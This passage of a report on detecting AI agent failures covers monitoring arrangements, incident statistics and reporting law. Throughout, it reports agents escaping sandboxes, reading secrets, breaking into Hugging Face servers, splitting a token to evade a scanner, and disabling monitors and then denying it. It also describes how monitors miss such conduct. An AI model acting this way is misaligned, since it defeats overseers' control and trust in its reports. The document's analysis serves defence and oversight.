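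Different people also knew about different parts of the problem. The team that saw the internet access in May also saw agents sending each other unauthorised messages. The staff who handled the June alert linked it to the same kind of messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the messages existed or how much they mattered. Staff therefore repaired a damaged service and restarted the evaluations, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July.

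That restart weakens the simplest lesson from the case, that OpenAI should have stopped the run sooner. The Next Web drew this lesson in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI conceded only that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, six days before the break-in, and the break-in still happened. Stopping the run on 27 June would have helped only if, before restarting the agents, OpenAI had also changed what they could do.

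OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it designed that monitoring after it knew what to look for. Even if the claim is correct, the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. An extra alert is useful if the person who receives it will stop the run when in doubt.

The response to the last alert was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's own systems. The Next Web points out that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. AISI ended its runs within an hour. It had fewer systems to deal with, but its staff also started reading the agent's record within minutes, which showed them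 what the agent was doing to people outside.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

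People who read the dates afterwards see only the warnings that turned out to matter. The on-call team saw them among other alerts. An outsider who doesn't know how many of those other alerts proved harmless can't tell whether the June decision was careless or unlucky. The May sighting is harder to excuse, because forbidden internet access breaches isolation whatever its purpose.

### How typical these cases are

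METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. It excludes plain mistakes, so the shop's agent with its loosened matching rule would probably not appear.

| Source of the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models | 21 |
| METR's own tests of models | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
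| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic's publications. This may only be because Anthropic looks for such incidents and describes them in enough detail for METR to use, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more than others. METR's own tests produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it included the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

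In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. METR still concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. OpenAI later reported, in October 2026, that agents had disabled or disrupted monitoring tools during two internal programming tasks, according to the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt.

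METR's list includes only incidents that somebody caught, so it would look much the same whether or not other agents had erased the evidence of their actions. A larger list would not remove this limit on METR's conclusion. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies either kept to themselves or never caught.

METR concludes that monitoring would work on these incidents "if applied". AISI had no monitor following its test runs, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on programming agents used by its own staff, rather than on research runs like these. In both organisations, the agents with the most dangerous skills were working where there was less monitoring.

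The security company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026, covering July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

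This is disclosure delay, not detection delay. A company that finds a failure within an hour and spends ten weeks investigating it has the same disclosure delay as one that finds it on the sixty-ninth day and publishes on the seventieth. But a company can't disclose a failure of its own agent before it knows about it, so the detection delay in each incident is at most the disclosure delay. The median detection delay for these incidents is therefore no more than 70 days, and may be far less.

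How long an incident went undisclosed depends on which event counts as its start, and that can be hard to decide. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began but 56 days after agents got onto the internet in late May. Either event is a defensible starting point.

The ledger probably also understates how long companies take to disclose incidents. An incident that began on 1 September could be in it by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Suppose ten incidents begin each month for 15 months, and companies disclose half of them after one month and half after ten. By the end, the ledger would contain 70 of the quick disclosures but only 25 of the slow ones. The slow ones would make up 26% of the ledger, although they account for half of all incidents. If the number of incidents is growing, the distortion is larger, because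 more of them are recent.

Outsiders usually can't work out the detection delay from what companies publish. Only 24% of the incidents in the ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that companies disclose too little, but the Meta case fits its description well. Some delay has a good reason. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but accepted that a company may need time to fix a weakness. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, said separately that users may need to hear before the public does.

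By the ledger's standard, most of the cases in this section became public unusually fast. Crane wrote about his database the next day, and Lan Tian published four days after the agent's first message. The Meta story reached the press the following week. In several of these cases, a victim or bystander published the account. They had no investigation to finish, and Lan Tian had a funny story to tell. Failures that hurt only the operator have no outside victim or bystander to report them.

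### Failures missing from every list

All five cases eventually produced something hard to overlook, such as an outage, a bill or a strange flow of data. None resembles the agent that scans only half of a company's servers each night and reports no intruders. Case reports can't show how common such hidden failures are, because they include only failures that someone found.

This affects the recorded delays as well as the number of incidents. A failure that takes two years to find may not be on any list yet, because people have used agents in large numbers for only a short time. A failure that nobody finds has no detection delay to record. An average over known cases leaves out both, so it makes detection look faster than it is.

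Careful operators can look worse than careless ones because they find and report more failures. After one alert, AISI searched all 122 records and published ten bad runs. An organisation that had only ended the suspicious run would have published one or none. If regulators or customers compared organisations by the number of incidents they report, they would reward the less careful one.

Case reports also rarely give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate a failure rate, though AISI does. For PocketOS, even the number of earlier runs by the same agent would help, because a deletion in the tenth run calls for very different precautions from one in the ten thousandth.

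An operator can estimate how many failures remain undetected in their records by using a method biologists developed to count animals they can't see. Two people independently review the same 200 runs. Suppose one finds ten failures and the other finds eight, with four on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If that reviewer found 40% of all failures, the eight they found would be 40% of about 20. Together the two reviewers found 14, so about six remain undetected.

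The estimate assumes that a failure one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. That is unlikely to be true of agents' work, since some failures are obvious and others look fine to everybody. The reviewers' lists then overlap more than the estimate assumes, and the number of failures both missed is higher than six. If two reviewers found exactly the same ten failures, the estimate would be that none were missed, even though both may have overlooked the same others.

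## Monitoring arrangements and the rules that require them

An operator can roughly estimate how many failures were missed by comparing two reviewers' lists, but only after the agents have acted. To shorten the delay, the operator has to arrange beforehand for software to stop an agent, or for a person to hear about a problem while stopping the agent still helps.

### Approval before irreversible actions

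An approval step is software that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries a listed action, such as sending mail or deleting data, the software holds it until a person approves it. If that person reads the request properly, they can stop a harmful action before it happens. In the shop, the agent would have finished merging at 03:10 and waited until the owner sat down at 07:30. The wait would have done no harm, because no customer was expecting a statement before breakfast, but an agent that handles urgent orders could lose a night's work this way.

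The list of actions that need approval has to be short because people read requests less carefully after seeing many of them, as Anthropic's test with a dangerous command suggested. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a run of 300 actions produces only two or three requests. The content of the requests matters too. The owner would probably have said yes to "Send the statements?", but a request that displayed a few statements from newly merged customers might have included one that listed two people's orders.

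Requiring approval can't prevent harm from actions that nobody listed as needing it, so the wrong merges would have continued all night. It also fails if the agent decides which actions need approval. PocketOS's agent guessed that its delete command would affect only a test environment. Software at the hosting company could have held the command for approval regardless of the agent's guess.

### Limits on time, spending and steps

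A limit is enforced by a counter outside the agent, which ends the run when the time, spending or number of actions reaches a set value. It caps the loss even if nobody notices the failure. Operators can base the limit on earlier runs, but a tight one also stops good runs, as the cap on tool calls in BizAgentBench would have done. Pausing the run at the limit and requesting an extension is less disruptive than ending it.

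A limit on how many actions an agent can take per hour slows the growth of undetected errors, while a limit on the total it can take before a review caps their number. With a maximum of 20 statements an hour, the shop's agent would have misdirected about 87 statements by 07:30 instead of 430, and the number would have kept growing. With a maximum of 50 statements before somebody reviewed them, it would have misdirected 50, however late the owner slept.

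A spending limit should apply to the account that pays as well as to each run. If each run may spend $20 and an agent can start 50 more runs, it can spend over $1,000 without breaking the limit. Limits also can't catch harm that an agent does without exceeding them. The shop's agent, for example, used no more computing time to merge the wrong customers than to merge the right ones.

### Heartbeats and renewal timers

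A heartbeat is a signal that a running system sends at regular intervals. A separate program raises an alert when the signals stop. If the signals come every h minutes and the program raises an alert after k misses, the mean delay between a crash and the alert is (k − ½)h minutes. With a signal every five minutes and an alert after three misses, the operator hears of a crash after 10 to 15 minutes.

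A plain heartbeat shows only that the agent is running, and the shop's agent was running all night. A heartbeat is more useful if it also reports how much work the agent has done. The agent that scans a company's servers could report how many it reached, so that a count of 400 instead of the usual 800 triggers an alert on the first night.

With a renewal timer, the run stops unless somebody extends it. If the shop's owner had set a four-hour timer at 22:00 and gone to bed, the agent would have stopped at 02:00, with about 570 wrong merges to undo and no misdirected mail. The timer limits how long the agent can run without anyone's involvement. But people can renew it without checking the agent's work, and an operator who writes a script to renew it removes the protection.

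Stopping an agent partway through an operation can cause damage, such as leaving a half-moved database unusable. The timer should therefore give the agent a short, fixed time to finish or reverse the operation before cutting it off.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also pause to ask a question when it is unsure. Asking before it acts prevents a failure, but only if the agent treats its uncertainty as a reason to ask. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent that couldn't find a child's ticket price estimated one and carried on.

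Operators can make asking more dependable by choosing conditions that a program can test. If the shop's owner had set the run to pause whenever merges ran at more than twice the rate of the first half hour, it would have paused at about 23:40. The owner also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody answers. It can wait, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it makes its own choice after an hour without a reply, an owner who is asleep loses the chance to decide.

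### Review after the run

OpenAI has described a large system for reviewing its own coding agents' work after the fact. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, March 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' actions and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of a session. The monitor gives each problem a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people.

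The 30 minutes begin when the session ends, so a failure in the first minute of an eight-hour session could go unreviewed for eight and a half hours. OpenAI acknowledged that faster review would be safer and might eventually allow checks before an action.

In five months the system read tens of millions of sessions. None from real use reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many of them from tests by OpenAI's staff. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, and about seven a day, which a small team can investigate.

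The low number of alerts could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI said it could not yet measure the miss rate with confidence. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported on their own, but employees report only what they notice. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local set-ups, was outside the system. That could still be up to 10,000 unmonitored sessions in every ten million, and people with such set-ups may well be using agents in unusual ways.

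### Live monitors that can pause a run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company moved from reviewing finished runs towards intervening while runs are in progress. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying.

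In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat program, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method into their own entries. In another case, a scanner blocked a command that contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

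A check that examines each action separately could approve every step of such a sequence. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged every miss to be of low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which failed only because it timed out. The low rating is fair only if it ignores what the command would have done had it succeeded. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in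 the several weeks since.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, objects that repeatedly fixing the latest failure leaves a developer "sitting on a time bomb". The replay test doesn't address this objection, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the incidents it replayed. The weeks of real use are better evidence, but they are few, and any failures the monitor missed would not be counted. Letting the user decide whether to resume is also a weakness, because that user wants the task finished. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see.

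### What changed after the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face came from research runs that this monitoring did not cover. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* extended the monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of the stronger Astra model with tools.

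In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. These are slower and more expensive, and they read the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If a serious security breach looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

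The second half hour may matter more than the first. In June, OpenAI's on-call team received an alert but advised that the run did not need to stop. The new rule requires staff who are unsure to pause the run.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives later figures from the end of October. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face case, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured address system. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

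Even a quick alert is little help if operators can't stop the agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which appears to cover the same incident, adds in its headline that the kill switch failed. Operators should test the switch as well as the monitor, on a run whose loss would not matter.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a monitor may pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user reviews the action. If a company's own software runs the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead. OpenAI warns that the monitor may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long runs. An operator who leaves such an agent running overnight should therefore have an alert for when it stops.

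Agents can also disable their monitors. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat program, switched off the security team's alerts while repairing a testing system. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. OpenAI had also seen agents start software with monitoring switched off, and had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The monitor should run where the agent can't change it, and a missing record should trigger an alert.

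Agents' reasoning may also become harder to read. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that safety experts worry about recurrent depth, a method OpenAI used in part of Astra to make it more efficient. They fear that it could hasten the point at which people can no longer follow how agents reason. The agent's actions would still be visible, and detectors of internal activity might replace some of the lost information, but a monitor would have less warning of what the agent was about to do.

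### Sampled audits

In a sampled audit, a person closely reads finished runs chosen at random, including runs that raised no alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of the company's current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitors. Without such audits, an operator learns about a monitor's false alarms but hardly ever about its misses.

Audits are good at finding common faults. If a fault affects 5% of runs, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad run, and takes about ten hours to read at ten minutes per run. If the fault affects 0.1% of runs, the same chance requires a sample of nearly 3,000 and 500 hours of reading. Both figures hold only if the auditor recognises every bad run. An auditor who recognises 39% of them, the share of silent defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed, needs about 150 runs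 for the same chance of finding the common fault.

| Arrangement | Delay it leaves | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | None, if the person reads the request | Actions missing from the list |
| Limits on time, spending or steps | Until the counter runs out | Harm that stays within the limit |
| Heartbeat | A few missed signals | An agent that is busy doing the wrong thing |
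| Renewal timer | At most the timer's length | Harm before it runs out, or after a careless renewal |
| Agent that stops to ask | None, if it asks first | Mistakes the agent makes without doubt |
| Live monitor with power to pause | Minutes, plus the response | Harm done in seconds, and runs outside its coverage |
| After-the-fact review | The rest of the run, plus the wait for a reviewer | Anything in time to stop it |
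| Sampled audit | Days or weeks | Most rare failures |

### How many alerts people can handle

Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a day and 0.1% of the runs, or ten, go wrong. A monitor catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the runs that go right. It produces nine real alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 109 takes about 18 hours, more than two people can do in a working day.

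If the company has one reviewer with eight hours, that person can check 48 alerts. Taken in random order, those include about four of the nine real ones, so the company finds about 40% of its bad runs even though the monitor flags 90% of them. Raising the monitor's catch rate to 95% would hardly help. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would leave 19 alerts, which the reviewer could check in about three hours.

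A second check can reduce the number of alerts that reach a person. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, about 18 or 19 alerts remain. A monitor with several stages can therefore use a first stage that raises false alarms fairly often.

The proportion of real alerts in this example isn't unusually low. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 5.8% of them were genuine risks. People who work through such a list develop alert fatigue, which means they begin to expect each alert to be false and dismiss it faster.

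A survey by ProjectDiscovery suggests that false alarms are only part of the problem. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) reports that nearly half of security teams at large organisations closed or postponed findings without fully checking them, for lack of time. Among these teams, 57% said that at least three quarters of the findings they did check were real, so they had good reason to think the ones they skipped mattered. The survey covers software weaknesses and comes from a company in the security business, but overworked reviewers of agents would probably do the same.

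Severity levels help by setting a deadline for each alert. An alert that an agent may be attacking another company's systems should wake somebody up, while an alert that an agent used a slightly broader permission than it needed can wait for a weekly review. The level should reflect what the action could have done, so that a destructive command that timed out still counts as serious.

Every serious alert also needs one owner, named on the rota, with the authority to stop the run, and a deputy who gets the alert if the owner doesn't respond within a few minutes. At OpenAI in the early summer, different teams knew different parts of the problem. Paging three teams at once makes a response more likely, but each team may wait for another to decide.

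Responding to an anomaly can take much longer than detecting it. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) describes an Abnormal AI survey in which just over half of respondents needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish the investigation and repair. That figure covers all anomalies, not only those involving agents. If an agent can do harm in the meantime, its owner should pause it before investigating.

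### The cost of watching every run

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that most companies lack the means to do the monitoring that regulators expect. A bank that logged every step of every agent would pay a great deal to store and process the records, and other companies would hold some of the data. Using AI to do the monitoring adds to the cost, and OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

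Whether that is too much depends on how much damage a bad run would do. Suppose a run uses $10 of computing, so monitoring it costs $2. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong and the monitor stops 90% of those in time, the monitoring pays for itself when a bad run would do more than about $2,200 of damage. Reviewers add little to the cost. At $60 an hour, the 109 reviews in the earlier example come to 11 cents for each of the 10,000 runs.

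Monitoring can also be made to use much less computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers, which look for forbidden content in a model's output. Anthropic cut the classifiers' computing overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. Monitors of agents may need more computing power than this, because judging a long sequence of actions is harder than judging a piece of text.

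Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies start by monitoring high-stakes agents heavily and others lightly. This is sensible, but companies can misjudge the stakes. At Meta, an agent with the seemingly harmless task of answering questions on an internal forum exposed company data for almost two hours. It is safer to rank agents by what they can access and what people will do on their advice than by how harmless their task sounds.

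### Slow and scattered misconduct

A second objection to monitoring is that it misses harm that builds up in small steps. OpenAI's answer was to read the whole run, which catches a token split in two unless the pieces are in different runs. A standing agent that starts a new session every morning may cause harm over many sessions without doing anything alarming in any one of them. Ten agents can also each do a tenth of something that any monitor would block if one agent did it all.

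Operators can compare runs with each other. Suppose an agent that handles complaints pays out 0.5% more in refunds each week than the week before. An alarm for weekly changes above 5% never goes off, although refunds are 30% higher after a year. If the operator compares each week with the first, the same alarm goes off in week eleven. It also helps to monitor resources the agents share, such as the database or the network. The UK AI Security Institute caught its runaway test through network traffic.

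These methods require a record of normal behaviour, which often doesn't exist for agents. In Abnormal AI's survey, nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. Slow misconduct therefore remains harder to detect than a sudden break-in, though it also gives the operator more time.

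### Limits set beforehand or intervention during the run

Some philosophers want to move most of the effort away from watching. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may learn too late that the agent has disclosed unpublished work.

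Baum and colleagues propose that an agent's human supervisor write an agenda before the agent starts, setting out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects the records and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda. They base this partly on human delegation, in which a manager usually sets goals and assesses the results instead of watching a subordinate work. A human subordinate also learns much of what the manager cares about from colleagues and conversation. An agent may not, so the supervisor has to make it explicit.

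They also argue that she must answer to the people affected when the agent does harm, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. By this standard, the shop's owner would owe customers an explanation even if she had written careful instructions.

The main argument against relying on limits, such as sandboxes and restricted permissions, is that somebody has to foresee the failure. Srikumar and Nguyen make this argument and say that monitoring exists for failures nobody can predict. Written limits may also fail. OpenAI's long-running model was clearly instructed to post only to Slack, but it followed a conflicting instruction and broke out of its sandbox to do so.

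But live intervention also has limits, since nobody can interrupt a nine-second deletion. The choice depends mostly on how fast the harm develops and whether anyone can undo it. If the harm is done in seconds, only limits and prior approval help. If it is slow and reversible, inspection the next day is usually enough. Live monitoring is most useful when harm takes minutes or hours to become permanent, as in the shop between 23:10 and 03:10, or at OpenAI between the agents' escape and the break-in.

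Baum and colleagues would keep live intervention, and their agenda includes tripwires that call a person in during the run. The disagreement is therefore about what an operator should work on next. A shop with one owner and no night staff should work on limits. A company whose agents can attack other people's computers needs both limits and live intervention, because it can't list every way such an agent might get out.

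### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The shop's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

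Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, a deployer, which in most cases is the operator, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, whereas the shop's server kept its detailed log for eight hours.

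None of these articles specifies how often a system must be checked or how long a failure may go undetected. Baum and colleagues think that an agenda set beforehand can arguably satisfy Article 14. That seems plausible if the agenda's tripwires alert someone who can stop the agent, but doubtful if nobody looks until morning. Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical and consider the Act ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

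The law does set time limits for reporting:

| Rule | Who must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident with a high-risk system | Mainly the provider | 15 days after becoming aware, ten for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, critical safety incident | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
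| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident occurred |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), breach of personal data | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |

Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, already have to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The two state laws cover developers, so a company that only uses an agent has no reporting deadline under them.

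California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that removes its monitor and then denies doing so might meet the deception condition but not the risk condition.

All of the reporting periods begin when a company learns of the incident or confirms it, so a company that takes two months to notice a failure can still report it on time. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, which makes it riskier not to check, but it leaves the frequency of checks to the provider's instructions. If the shop has customers in the EU, its 72 hours began on Wednesday morning, when the owner opened the complaint, and might never have begun if nobody had complained.
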